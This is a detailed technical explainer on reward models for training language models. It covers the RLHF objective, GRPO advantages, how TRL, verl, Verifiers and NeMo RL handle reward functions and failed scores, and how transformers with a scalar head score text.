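# Reward models for language models: what they take in, what they return, and how feedback becomes a scalar reward

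## The reward model's place in training a language model

A reward model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a number meant to represent the text's quality. Developers use it to train language models by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system makes many attempts at a task, receives a number for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored higher. When the reward model has learned from people's judgements, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as now just one part of post-training, the work that turns a model trained on web text into a usable product.

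OpenAI published an early demonstration in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained versions of the language model GPT-3 this way and called them InstructGPT. Their hired labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

The language model being trained is called the *policy*. The *prompt* is the text given to the policy, and the *response* is the text the policy generates in reply.

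### How a response comes about, and why it needs a number

A policy builds its response out of *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the prompt, the policy assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the policy again on the slightly longer text. This goes on until the draw produces a special end marker or the response reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product with one factor per token:

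π(y | x) = π(y_1 | x) × π(y_2 | x, y_1) × π(y_3 | x, y_1, y_2) × …

Here π is the policy. Since every token is a random draw, the same prompt yields different responses on different runs.

Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation of why summer is warmer than winter, suitable for a ten-year-old and no longer than three sentences. The policy generates four responses. Response A explains in two plain sentences that the Earth leans, so in summer our half faces the Sun more directly. Response B gives the same explanation in the vocabulary of an astronomy lecture. Response C gets the lean right but runs to eleven sentences. Response D is short and friendly but wrongly says that summer is warmer because the Earth is closer to the Sun. A careful reader ranks them A, B, C, D, from best to worst. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings like this one, with four to nine responses per prompt.

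How should the policy learn from that? Ordinary training of a language model relies on an existing text, in which every position has a correct next token. Nobody has written the text that response C ought to have been. Nor is there an obvious formula for "clear to a ten-year-old" that a programmer could build into the training code. Reinforcement learning gets round both problems, because it needs only a verdict on whatever the policy produced. Lambert writes the basic update as a product of two things:

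Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(y | x)

The first factor, Ψ, is a single number that measures how good response y was. The second factor is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters θ to make y more likely. The update moves θ in that direction if Ψ is positive and in the opposite direction if Ψ is negative, which makes y less likely.

In most textbook problems, the environment supplies this number. Lambert's *Training Overview* gives the example of a thermostat that learns to hold a room at 70°F, where the room's temperature determines how well it is doing. A response about the seasons has no comparable measurement. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes the reward model as filling the environment's role, with the difference that developers build it. The reward model usually gives one number for the entire response, so the number doesn't show which of C's eleven sentences lowered it.

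### Text in, scalar out

A reward model takes in text and returns "a scalar reward which should numerically represent the human preference", as Nathan Lambert and three co-authors put it in Hugging Face's 2022 introduction, *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*. A scalar is a single number. The text is the prompt joined to the response, since a response can only be good or bad as a reply to something.

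The definition leaves open what happens between input and output. One language model may do the whole job, or a modular system may do it in stages. The article gives the example of a model that ranks several outputs, followed by a step that converts the ranking to a reward. Here, the *score* is the raw number that a scorer gives, and the *reward* is the number that reaches the training algorithm after any conversion or rescaling.

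According to the article, a scalar reward is crucial if existing reinforcement learning algorithms are to work with the system. A policy produces responses at random, so a single response can't show how good the policy is. The algorithms therefore maximise the expected reward, which is the average over all prompts and all the responses the policy might give, and they estimate it from a batch of samples. This requires a reward that can be averaged and whose averages can be ranked.

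If a reward model returned two scores per response, we could average each one, but the averages would not always show which of two policies is better. Suppose one policy averages 0.8 for accuracy and 0.3 for clarity, while another averages 0.5 for accuracy and 0.6 for clarity. To rank them, somebody has to decide how to weigh accuracy against clarity, and that decision combines the two scores into one.

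A ranking alone can't always determine which of two policies is better, because it doesn't include how much better one response is than another. Suppose four responses are ranked A, B, C, D from best to worst. A steady policy always writes B, while an erratic one writes A half the time and D the other half. With rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, the steady policy averages 0.7 and the erratic one 0.55. With rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the ranking is the same, but the erratic policy wins by 0.55 to 0.5. Converting a ranking into rewards therefore requires choosing the size of the gaps between responses.

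When can one number do justice to a set of preferences at all? Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from a classical theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern about preferences between gambles. (A policy is a gamble in this sense, with responses as the prizes.) An expected value of one number can represent such preferences if and only if they meet four conditions:

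- Completeness: of any two gambles, the judge prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a judge who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: mixing the same third outcome into both gambles, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

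Bowling and colleagues add a condition about rewards spread over time, which hardly matters when each response earns a single reward. Completeness seems the condition most likely to fail in language tasks. A reader may be unable to rank a truthful but hurtful response against a kind but evasive one, which is different from thinking them equally good. A scalar cannot record that difference, but the training algorithm requires one. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues more generally that scalar rewards can encode only goals free of incomparable and incommensurable values, and recommends that designers keep this restriction in mind.

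### The objective and the KL penalty

With a reward r(x, y) for every prompt and response, the standard objective for RLHF is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Training maximizes the average reward minus a *KL penalty* for departing from a *reference model* π_ref, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, multiplied by the coefficient β.

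For a single response, Ouyang and colleagues subtract β times the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) from the reward. Suppose training has made response A ten times as likely as it was under the reference model. The logarithm of ten is about 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the deduction is about 0.23, which is more than A's lead over B in the first set of rewards above.

The penalty is needed because a reward model is only a stand-in for the reader. Without it, according to Hugging Face's article, optimisation can start to produce gibberish that the reward model still scores highly. The size of β varies widely in practice. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used 0.04. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), which trains on tasks without checkable answers, used 0.1. An example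 configuration for reasoning tasks in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses 0.001, and Lambert reports that many code bases for training reasoning now switch the penalty off. Presumably developers need it less where a program checks the final answer, since gibberish seldom contains the right one.

### From reward to advantage

Training algorithms usually multiply the update by the *advantage*, a measure of how much better a response did than expected, rather than by the reward itself. A reward of 0.6 gives a positive advantage on a prompt where the policy usually earns 0.3 and a negative one where it usually earns 0.9. Algorithms differ in how they estimate the expected reward.

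*DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheap way of doing so, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy generates a group of G responses to the same prompt, each response i receives a reward r_i, and its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the response gets the same advantage. For rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.25, which gives advantages of roughly 1.18 for A, 0.39 for B, 0 for C and −1.57 for D. Training pushes the policy strongly away from the false explanation and towards the clear one, but neither towards nor away from the rambling one. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate varies with the size of the group and with the convention for computing the standard deviation.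 Under the other common convention, D's advantage is −1.36.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used, gets the expected reward from a second network. This network predicts at each token how much reward is still to come, so tokens in the same response can have different advantages. PPO also subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO includes it in the training objective as a separate term.

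PPO's second network is typically about as large as the policy, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) estimates that dropping it roughly halves the memory and computation of training. GRPO drops this network but needs more sampled responses per question. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64, though later set-ups use fewer, with 16 in the *TRL documentation* and 8 in the work on expert-guided rubrics.

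GRPO also changes which properties of a reward model matter. Only differences within a group count, so it does no harm if scores run high on easy prompts and low on hard ones. Ties are harmful because if all four responses receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. The search-agent experiments compared three kinds of reward over three random seeds. A reward for exact matches alone came last every time, even when success was measured by exact matches, and the gains came from a reward that gave partial credit for overlapping words. Ties are one plausible explanation, though not the only one.

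*Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) tested which parts of GRPO matter by removing them. Training was unstable when it used raw rewards instead of advantages, and also when it ignored responses with negative advantages. Removing the cap on update size that GRPO inherits from PPO did no harm, and the simplified algorithm beat GRPO on 17 of 27 tasks. The experiments covered only models small enough for the available hardware, but they suggest that converting rewards to advantages, by comparing each response with others, accounts for much of GRPO's effectiveness.

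### Where feedback enters

People mostly contribute before reinforcement learning starts. They compare or rank responses, and their judgements become training data for the reward model, commonly through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Ouyang and colleagues had rankings for 33,000 prompts, and the 31,000 prompts they then used for PPO had no human labels. This division of labour is hard to avoid because reinforcement learning needs so many scores. One pass over *DeepSeekMath*'s roughly 144,000 questions, with 64 responses each, requires more than nine million.

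Models and programs can supply those scores during training. A *judge model* is a language model that evaluates a response by writing a verdict or a score. A *verifier* is a program that checks the response against a known answer or a test. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists unit tests and theorem provers among the examples. Training with a verifier is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the RLHF objective with the reward model replaced.

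Rankings of new responses come later, between judgement and reward. During training, a system may rank responses A, B, C and D, for example by running a tournament in which a judge model decides each match, and then convert each rank into a reward. This is the modular arrangement in the 2022 definition.

Developers combine these sources. According to Lambert, the last stage of training for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and reward models for general preferences. The question about summer would need both. A few lines of code can count C's sentences and check that it broke the limit, but they cannot detect that A would make more sense to a child than B.

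## What the training program passes to a reward function and expects back

A judge model scored the four responses about summer for clarity, and a few lines of code checked them against the sentence limit. A training program can use either one through a *reward function*, which is any code the program calls to get rewards. The function must accept the inputs the program passes and return the output it expects, but it can get the rewards from a fixed rule, a reward model or a call to a judge model on another company's servers.

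Every training library defines its own interface for reward functions. Four current libraries are TRL, from Hugging Face, which reached version 1.12 in September 2026; verl, from the Chinese company ByteDance; Verifiers, which is built around scoring functions; and NeMo RL, from the chip maker NVIDIA. Many of the differences between them are just in naming, but two affect training: whether a function receives one response or several, and what happens when it cannot produce a score.

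### One rule in several libraries

Take the sentence limit. Suppose the dataset has a column called `max_sentences`, which holds a 3 for the question about summer. A TRL function that enforces the limit could look like this, where `count_sentences` is a small helper:

```python
def sentence_limit(completions, max_sentences, **kwargs):
    return [1.0 if count_sentences(c) <= m else 0.0
            for c, m in zip(completions, max_sentences)]
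```

TRL calls the responses `completions`. According to Hugging Face, the trainer uses keyword arguments to pass the function the prompts, the responses, the responses' token ids (the integers that stand for tokens) and every other column of the dataset. It also passes the current training state, so that rewards can change during training, and two logging helpers. The `**kwargs` at the end of the function's parameters collects any arguments the function doesn't use. In Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, the source file for TRL's GRPO trainer, the program repeats each column's values so that every response has its own copy. The function returns a list with one float (a decimal number) per response, or None where the function doesn't apply.

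A developer can also give TRL the name of a reward model instead of a function, and the trainer then runs the model itself.

In verl, the function handles one response per call and always has the same four arguments:

```python
def compute_score(data_source, solution_str, ground_truth, extra_info):
    limit = extra_info["max_sentences"]
    return 1.0 if count_sentences(solution_str) <= limit else 0.0
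```

In verl, a reward function receives four arguments. `data_source` names the dataset the prompt came from, so one function can apply different rules to different datasets. `solution_str` is the response, `ground_truth` is the reference answer, and `extra_info` holds everything else. The prompt has no argument of its own, but a judge model needs it. An example in *Reward Loop*, Ding's guide to how verl computes rewards, reads the question from `extra_info`, where whoever prepares the dataset has to put it first.

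The function may return a float or a dictionary with a "score" entry. If it returns a dictionary, verl uses "score" as the reward and records the other entries. It then puts the reward at the position of the response's last token and zeros everywhere else.

In the Verifiers library, a reward function that scores a single response declares only the arguments it needs, such as `completion`, `answer` or `info`, and the library supplies them. The function returns one float.

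NeMo RL puts scoring inside an *environment*, an object that can also supply the next turn of a conversation. NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL* describes an environment as taking a history of states and actions and returning an updated state and rewards. The method that does this in NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.environments.interfaces*, `step`, takes a batch of conversations with their metadata, such as a maths problem's reference answer. For each conversation, it returns the text to show the policy next, the updated metadata, any stop strings for the next turn, the reward, and a flag for whether the episode has ended. For a single question with a single answer, the flag is always true and only the reward matters.

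TRL also has environments but keeps the reward function separate. The function receives a list of environments, one per response, and reads whatever each one stored during the episode. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* recommends scoring the final state, such as whether the policy solved the puzzle, rather than the steps that led to it. It also reports that all-or-nothing rewards gave cleaner training signals than partial credit on Wordle and Sudoku, whereas partial credit did better in the search-agent experiments above. Hugging Face gives no figures, and the results may differ because the tasks do.

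### Why a ranking needs the whole group

A reward function can check whether response C breaks the sentence limit from C alone, but it must receive all four responses to determine whether B is the second-best. If A were replaced with a response worse than B, B would rank first without any change to its text. A function that receives only B therefore can't return a reward based on B's rank, however good its judge model is.

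Verifiers' *Reward Functions* covers this case with group functions, which receive all the responses to a prompt together and return a list of floats, one per response. One example gives 1 to the longer half of the group and 0 to the rest. It would reward C for its eleven sentences, so it is useful only as a template. Another gives 1 to every response whose answer matches the group's most common answer or the reference answer. A developer who wants rewards from a tournament or a judge model's ranking would also put that procedure in a group function.

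TRL's functions also take lists, but a list won't necessarily hold all the responses to a single prompt and nothing else. A batch can contain several prompts, so the function would have to sort the responses by prompt before ranking them. Large training runs also use several processes, typically one per GPU, and TRL calls the function separately in each process and collects the rewards afterwards. The developers note in a code comment that one group's responses may be on different processes. If A and B were on one GPU and C and D on another, each call would rank only two responses. There would be two winners and two losers, and the rambling C would tie with the clear A. A developer who wants rankings in TRL has to keep each group on one process or gather its responses before ranking them.

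With verl the matter is simpler, since `compute_score` receives one response and the ranking has to happen somewhere else.

A reward function that scores a group of responses together can't return anything until the slowest response in the group is finished, whereas one that scores single responses can start on each as it arrives.

### One batch through verl's reward loop

According to Ding, verl's reward manager splits a batch of responses into chunks and sends one chunk to each *reward worker*, a process that computes rewards. If the batch consists of responses A to D and there are two workers, one gets A and B and the other gets C and D. Each worker starts on all its responses at once, and what happens next depends on the scorer.

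When the reward comes from a rule, the worker calls `compute_score` on each response and runs no other model. Under the sentence-limit rule, responses A, B and D score 1 and C scores 0.

With a scalar reward model, the developer supplies the model's location and doesn't have to write a function. The worker formats the question and the response as input for the model, sends them to the server that runs it, and gets back a number. The scores for the four responses might be 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. The request in Ding's code switches off the activation function that would otherwise limit the output to a fixed range, so other responses could score below 0 or above 1.

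With a judge model, the developer has to supply both a model and a function, because the judge's output is prose and verl has no general way to turn prose into a number. Ding's example, for school-level maths problems, works in three steps:

1. The function inserts the question and the response into a template that asks for a verdict.
2. It sends this text to the judge model, which writes up to 4,096 tokens.
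3. It takes the last paragraph of the reply and converts it to a whole number, which becomes the score.

The example samples the judge's reply at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, so the same response may get a different score if it is judged again. Verifiers lists determinism, where possible, as a best practice, and its own judge example sets the temperature to 0.

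Some policies produce several separate outputs for one prompt, such as a page of notes and then an answer based on them. The whole sequence is called a *trajectory*. Only one of verl's trainers supports such trajectories, and by default verl scores only the last output, whether the scorer is a rule or a scalar reward model. If the notes contained the wrong cause of summer, such as the Earth's distance from the Sun, but the answer was correct, the reward would reflect only the answer. Developers often want this, but those who don't can write a custom reward manager, which receives all the outputs.

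### When scoring fails

The training algorithm needs a number even when scoring fails for reasons unrelated to the response. For example, a server might not reply, a judge model might write a sensible verdict in the wrong format, or the dataset might contain a reference answer that no program can read.

When scoring fails, the libraries' example code usually returns a reward of 0. The basic reward manager in verl scores responses one at a time, so a single response that takes very long to check delays the whole training run. Developers can set a time limit per response, which is off by default, and any response that exceeds it gets 0.0. Ding's judge example returns 0 whenever the last paragraph of the judge's output isn't a bare whole number, so a response scores 0 even if the judge ends with "8/10" or "Score: 8". The error-handling example in Verifiers catches every kind of failure and returns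 0.0.

Hugging Face gives an example of a function that looks for the final answer inside a marked box and returns 0 when there is no box. The 0 is correct here because the policy was supposed to produce the box, and the low reward helps train it to do so. When the reference answer is unreadable, the policy's own answer may still be good, and a 0 would mark it as bad. TRL's built-in accuracy function therefore returns None to show that the response has not been judged.

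To see how much harm a wrong 0 can do, suppose the judge model scores the four responses 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, but its verdict on A comes back in the wrong format. The table gives the GRPO advantages, calculated as before, in three cases.

| Response | Judge's score | All four scored | A's missing score set to 0 | A left out of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (clear and correct) | 0.9 | 1.18 | −1.31 | none |
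| B (correct, too technical) | 0.7 | 0.39 | 1.14 | 0.93 |
| C (correct, too long) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| D (short but wrong) | 0.2 | −1.57 | −0.61 | −1.39 |

With the default of 0, training pushes the policy away from A, the best response, about twice as hard as it does from D, the false one. The incorrect zero also lowers the group's average, so the rambling response C, which was neutral, now gets a clearly positive advantage. Leaving A out also changes the other three advantages, but D remains the only response that training discourages.

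In TRL's default mode, returning None for response A produces the column with the false zero, not the last column. The April 2026 version of Hugging Face's trainer converts None to NaN ("not a number", a marker for a missing value) and then adds up each response's rewards, skipping any NaN. If there is only one reward function, nothing is left to add, so the total is 0 and the trainer logs a warning. Having more functions doesn't change this, because skipping a term gives the same total as adding 0. The difference between None and 0 then shows up only in the log, where each function's average leaves out the missing scores.

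This is harmless when a dataset mixes tasks, which is the main use of None. A function for maths problems returns None for every response to a coding prompt, so the whole group gets the same treatment and a separate function supplies the scores. It causes problems when one response in a group has no score but the others do.

Another TRL mode, `normalize_then_sum`, preserves the distinction. The trainer computes each function's average and spread from the valid scores only, and counts a missing score as 0 after subtracting the average. Zero at that stage means "average for the group", so A gets an advantage of about 0 and the others keep the proportions in the last column.

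A default reward of 0 can also be too high. In one of Hugging Face's examples, a correct solution gets 1 and a wrong one gets −1. If a timeout gets 0 on that scale, a response that hangs the checking code scores higher than an ordinary wrong answer, and training will favour such responses.

If the judge failed, asking it again seems best, because that recovers A's real score and leaves the group intact. NeMo Gym, NVIDIA's companion library of environments, puts judge failures in their own category, and NVIDIA's *rollout reverification* includes an option to select only those cases for recovery. If the training example is at fault, NeMo RL has a loss multiplier that, according to NVIDIA, masks out an invalid example when set to 0.

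Either remedy requires knowing that a failure occurred, which a score of 0 alone doesn't show. NVIDIA's *rollout health* describes a benchmark that records a 0 whenever the model rejects a question for being too long. Because no result is missing, the run can look healthy. Recording the reason next to the score avoids this, and both TRL's logging helpers and verl's extra dictionary entries can store that reason.

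### Several rewards for one response

A developer can reward both clarity and the sentence limit by giving TRL a list of reward functions. The trainer adds up their results, each with a weight of 1 unless the developer sets `reward_weights`. The Verifiers library also uses weights, and it records the result of a function with a weight of 0 as a metric that doesn't affect the reward.

The weights can change how the responses rank. With equal weights, the judge's scores and the sentence rule add up to 1.9 for A, 1.7 for B, 0.6 for C and 1.2 for D. D, the false explanation, then scores higher than C, the accurate one that runs too long, although the careful reader ranked C above D. If the rule's weight is reduced to 0.2, the totals are 1.1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, which matches the reader's ranking. Any weight below 0.4 gives the same order.

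NVIDIA's *Environments for GRPO Training* explains that a NeMo RL environment may return either one reward per response or a row of several. If it returns several, the program stores them as `reward1`, `reward2` and so on, along with their sum, `total_reward`. GRPO trains on the total. The program keeps the components for a variant called GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation), which compares responses on each component before combining the results. TRL's `normalize_then_sum` uses the same method.

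Adding reward components before normalising them can hide differences between responses. Suppose a maths problem has one reward for a correct answer and another for the right format, each either 0 or 1, and a policy writes four responses. The first is correct but badly formatted, the next two are well formatted but wrong, and the last is wrong and badly formatted. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO gives the first three responses the same advantage, 0.58. If the program instead normalises each component across the four responses and then adds them, the correct response gets 0.73 and the two well-formatted ones get 0.42, before a final rescaling over the batch.

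That is an improvement here, but the method does not always give correctness more weight. With rewards of 0 or 1, it gives more weight to whichever component splits the group less evenly, so formatting would have gained weight if it had been the rare success. A developer who cares more about correct answers still has to set the weights to reflect that.

### Slow scorers

A rule that counts sentences finishes almost instantly, while a judge model on a remote server may take seconds. Libraries therefore accept *asynchronous* functions, which let the program do other work while a reply is pending. Hugging Face's trainer runs its asynchronous reward functions at the same time. If a judge takes five seconds and a service that tests code takes three, the program waits about five seconds instead of eight.

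This overlap is between functions, so a TRL function that sends its four responses to the judge one by one still waits four times. To avoid that, the function must send all four requests together, as an example in Verifiers does for a group of responses. In verl's reward loop, each response is a separate task, so the requests overlap without extra work by the developer.

Overlapping calls can exceed the request limits that outside services often set, so one reward manager that Ding lists limits how many calls run at once. Another runs the scoring code in a separate process, which helps with heavy calculations such as checking mathematical answers. Asynchronous calls don't speed these up because the processor is busy rather than waiting.

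By default, a reward model in verl shares its GPUs with the policy, so scoring can't begin until the policy has finished every response in the batch. A reward model with its own GPUs can score each response as soon as the policy finishes it, but those GPUs are then unavailable for training. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the reward model uses four of a machine's eight GPUs.

### Requirements common to the four libraries

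A reward function for GRPO has to meet the same conditions in all four libraries:

- The dataset contains everything the score depends on apart from the response itself, in a field that the function can read.
- Every response ends up with one number. If the function returns a list, the numbers are in the same order as the responses.
- A higher number means a better response.
- Scores for responses to the same prompt are on the same scale, because GRPO compares them.
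- The function finishes within a reasonable time, even on a malformed response.
- The developer has decided what a failed score should count as, and the log distinguishes it from a bad response.

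## How a neural network turns a text into one number

A training program sends the question about summer and response A to a reward model, which returns a number such as 0.9. Most reward models compute that number with a transformer, the same kind of neural network that writes the responses, but with a small change to its last layer.

### From text to score

First, the program joins the prompt and the response with a *chat template*, which adds markers for the start of the user's turn and the start and end of the reply. A tokeniser then splits the text into tokens and replaces each with its id.

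The transformer turns every id into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other positions in the text into each position's vector. The vector that leaves the last layer is that position's *hidden state*. A model that writes text multiplies the hidden state by a large matrix to get one number for every token in its vocabulary, and these numbers determine the probabilities of the next token. A reward model has a linear layer with a single output instead, called the *scalar head*:

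r(x, y) = w · h_T + b

Here h_T is the hidden state at position T, which holds the last real token. The vector w contains one learned weight for each entry of h_T, and b is a learned constant.

Suppose the program scores responses A to D together, the longest text has 300 tokens including the prompt, and each hidden state has 4,096 entries. In Lambert's implementation, the data would have these shapes:

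| Stage | Shape |
|---|---|
| Token ids | 4 × 300 |
| Hidden states | 4 × 300 × 4,096 |
| Hidden states at the last real tokens | 4 × 4,096 |
| Scores | 4 |

The head has only 4,097 parameters in this example, so telling good text from bad depends almost entirely on the layers below it. Developers therefore start from a trained language model. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts. Its reward model was built from a model that could already write such summaries, with a new head given small random weights. TRL gets the same structure by loading a text classifier with its number of labels set to one.

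### Why the score comes from the last token

Attention in these models limits each position's hidden state to information from its own token and the tokens before it, because the model originally learned to predict the next token without access to it. Only the last position's hidden state can therefore reflect the whole text.

Suppose response D begins "Summer is warmer because the Earth" and continues "is closer to the Sun". The hidden state at the word "Earth" is the same as if the sentence had continued correctly with "leans", so any score computed at that word would be the same for both responses.

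The head can still produce a number at every position, and Huang and colleagues print these numbers for one summary. They start at −4.87, are at −3.93 three tokens before the end, and reach 0.65 at the end marker. Training compared only the scores at the end marker and gave the earlier numbers no meaning, so the jump doesn't show that the summary improved dramatically in its last few words.

Some developers read the score elsewhere. According to Huang and colleagues, the researcher Andrej Karpathy has mentioned that OpenAI's newer systems use a special reward marker. In *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) also trained the scores of partial responses, pushing the scores at neighbouring positions closer together when the second token was a likely continuation of the first. With 40,000 training examples, this method raised average accuracy on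 the RewardBench benchmark from 73.0% to 75.8%. They also tried replacing the last token's score with a moving average over the final tokens.

### How the score goes wrong

Most mistakes in preparing the text don't cause an error message. The network returns a number for whatever it receives, and the number usually looks plausible.

The texts in a batch differ in length, but they are stored in a rectangular array, so the program fills the shorter rows with padding tokens. Code that reads the last column would score padding for every text except the longest. To find the last real token, Lambert's code counts the real tokens in each row and subtracts one, since positions start at 0. This works only if the padding is on the right. If a row has three padding tokens on the left and then five real tokens, the calculation gives position 4, which holds the second real token, but the last is at position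 7.

The two sides are easy to mix up because generating text requires padding on the left. Huang and colleagues padded prompts on the left for generation but whole texts on the right to train the reward model. After they adjusted for this, the choice of side changed their largest model's average score by only about 0.0005.

**A shared token for padding and ending.** Many language models have no padding token because, as Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* explains, their original training packs texts together until every row is full. Developers often use the end marker as padding instead, and TRL falls back on it if the tokeniser has no padding token. Huang and colleagues advise against this because training code usually ignores padding, so it would also ignore the real end marker, and the policy would never learn to stop. Their reward code also finds the end of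 a response by stepping back one position from the first padding token. With a shared token, it would stop one token too early and give the summary above a score of 0.24 instead of 0.65.

A response that reaches the length limit ends on an ordinary word instead of an end marker. According to Huang and colleagues, the reward model's score at that word is undefined, because training only used the score at the end marker. They replace it with −1, which also discourages the policy from running on. The constant has to suit the reward model's scale, though. In one of their examples, a complete summary from the policy before reinforcement learning scores −3.42 and the human-written summary scores −1.66, so a summary cut off halfway would have received a higher score than either.

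**Truncation.** If the program cuts a long response to fit the reward model, the score applies to a text that the policy didn't write. Response C broke the limit, but would seem to respect it if cut after its third sentence. TRL's reward trainer avoids cutting by dropping any comparison in which either text exceeds a maximum length, 1,024 tokens by default. But the reward model then learns nothing from long responses, which the policy may well write later. Huang and colleagues shortened long prompts by removing the last paragraph, so that the text didn't stop mid-sentence.

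The reward model and the policy may use different tokenisers or templates. Tokenisers split text differently. For example, the longest reference summary in Huang and colleagues' work has 48 tokens under one tokeniser and 53 under another. The ids differ too, so the policy's ids would stand for unrelated words in a reward model from another family. The program has to turn the response back into text and then apply the reward model's own template and tokeniser. A wrong template is harder to notice than wrong ids because the words are all correct. If the reward model was trained on texts that finish with an end marker, and the new template adds a line break after it, the score comes from a position that training never used.

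### Models that score every token or step

The same architecture can return many numbers per response. Three kinds of model do this, and they differ mainly in their training data.

An *outcome reward model* predicts, at every token, the probability that the response will end in a correct answer. It is trained on single responses, each labeled 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training copies the label onto every token of the response, so even a correct first step gets a 0 if the solution later fails. Across many responses with similar openings, the labels average out to roughly the probability of success.

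*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) introduced the token-level model, which makes a prediction at every token, and compared it with a model that makes one prediction per solution. The token-level model learned more slowly but was better in the end, while the other soon began to overfit, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones. To get a single score from a token-level model, a developer can take the prediction at the last token. Lambert also describes averaging the raw outputs over all tokens and converting the average to a probability.

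The early predictions can also save computation. *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* (2025) used them to continue only the most promising solutions to school maths problems, and reached the same accuracy with 23–33% fewer tokens.

A *process reward model* gives a score at the end of each reasoning step, for example at every blank line. *VersaPRM* (2025) defines its output for k steps as k numbers between 0 and 1. Training requires a label for every step, which can come from people, a judge model or an automatic procedure called Monte Carlo estimation. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had a language model finish the solution eight times from each step. The label was either the share of attempts that reached the correct answer, or 1 if any attempt did.

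These automatic labels measure whether a solution can still succeed, not whether the step is correct. The two can differ because a strong model may recover from a wrong step and a weak one may fail after a correct step. Zhang and colleagues tested how well models trained on each kind of label found the first error in a solution. The score, out of 100, combines performance on solutions with and without errors. Training on human labels gave a score of 56.5, compared with 46.5 for a judge model's labels and 40.1 for Monte Carlo labels, even though the human labels covered less than a third as many solutions.

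A process reward model can be a small network if it reuses the policy's computation. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) trained a two-layer network to score steps from the hidden states the policy already computes while writing. Weighting the votes among 64 responses by these scores gave results up to 4.2 percentage points better than using a separate reward model of 7 billion parameters. This design also rules out a mismatch between tokenisers. However, the paper used the scores to choose among responses from a fixed policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's hidden states, so the small network would probably need regular retraining.

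PPO's second network is a *value function*, which forecasts the remaining reward at each token. Its forecasts also include the KL penalties. Huang and colleagues initialize it as a copy of the reward model. It learns from the rewards that the current policy's responses earn and keeps learning as the policy changes, whereas an outcome reward model learns once from a fixed set of labels. PPO uses each forecast at its own token, so the forecasts don't need to be combined into one number.

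### From several scores to one

GRPO in its basic form needs one reward per response, so a process reward model's step scores have to become a single number. Suppose a policy answers a maths problem three times, in three steps each, and the step scores are as follows:

| Response | Step scores | Last | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
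| Q | 0.95, 0.50, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| R | 0.90, 0.80, 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

Each method ranks the responses in a different order. Q ranks first by the last score and by the mean, P by the minimum, and R by the product.

The right method depends on what a step score means. If it is the probability that the step is correct, given that the earlier steps are, then the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. But if it estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, the last score already takes the earlier steps into account, and multiplying would count the same uncertainty repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues tested this by using each method to pick the best of eight responses. The last score worked clearly better for models trained with Monte Carlo labels, while the product and the minimum worked better for those trained with human or judge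 labels.

Other experiments found smaller differences. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the last score and the product were at most one percentage point apart on average for the three policies with reported results. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the mean did slightly better than the minimum, but used the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof. The maximum did badly, as one would expect, since one good step can't make up for a mistake elsewhere.

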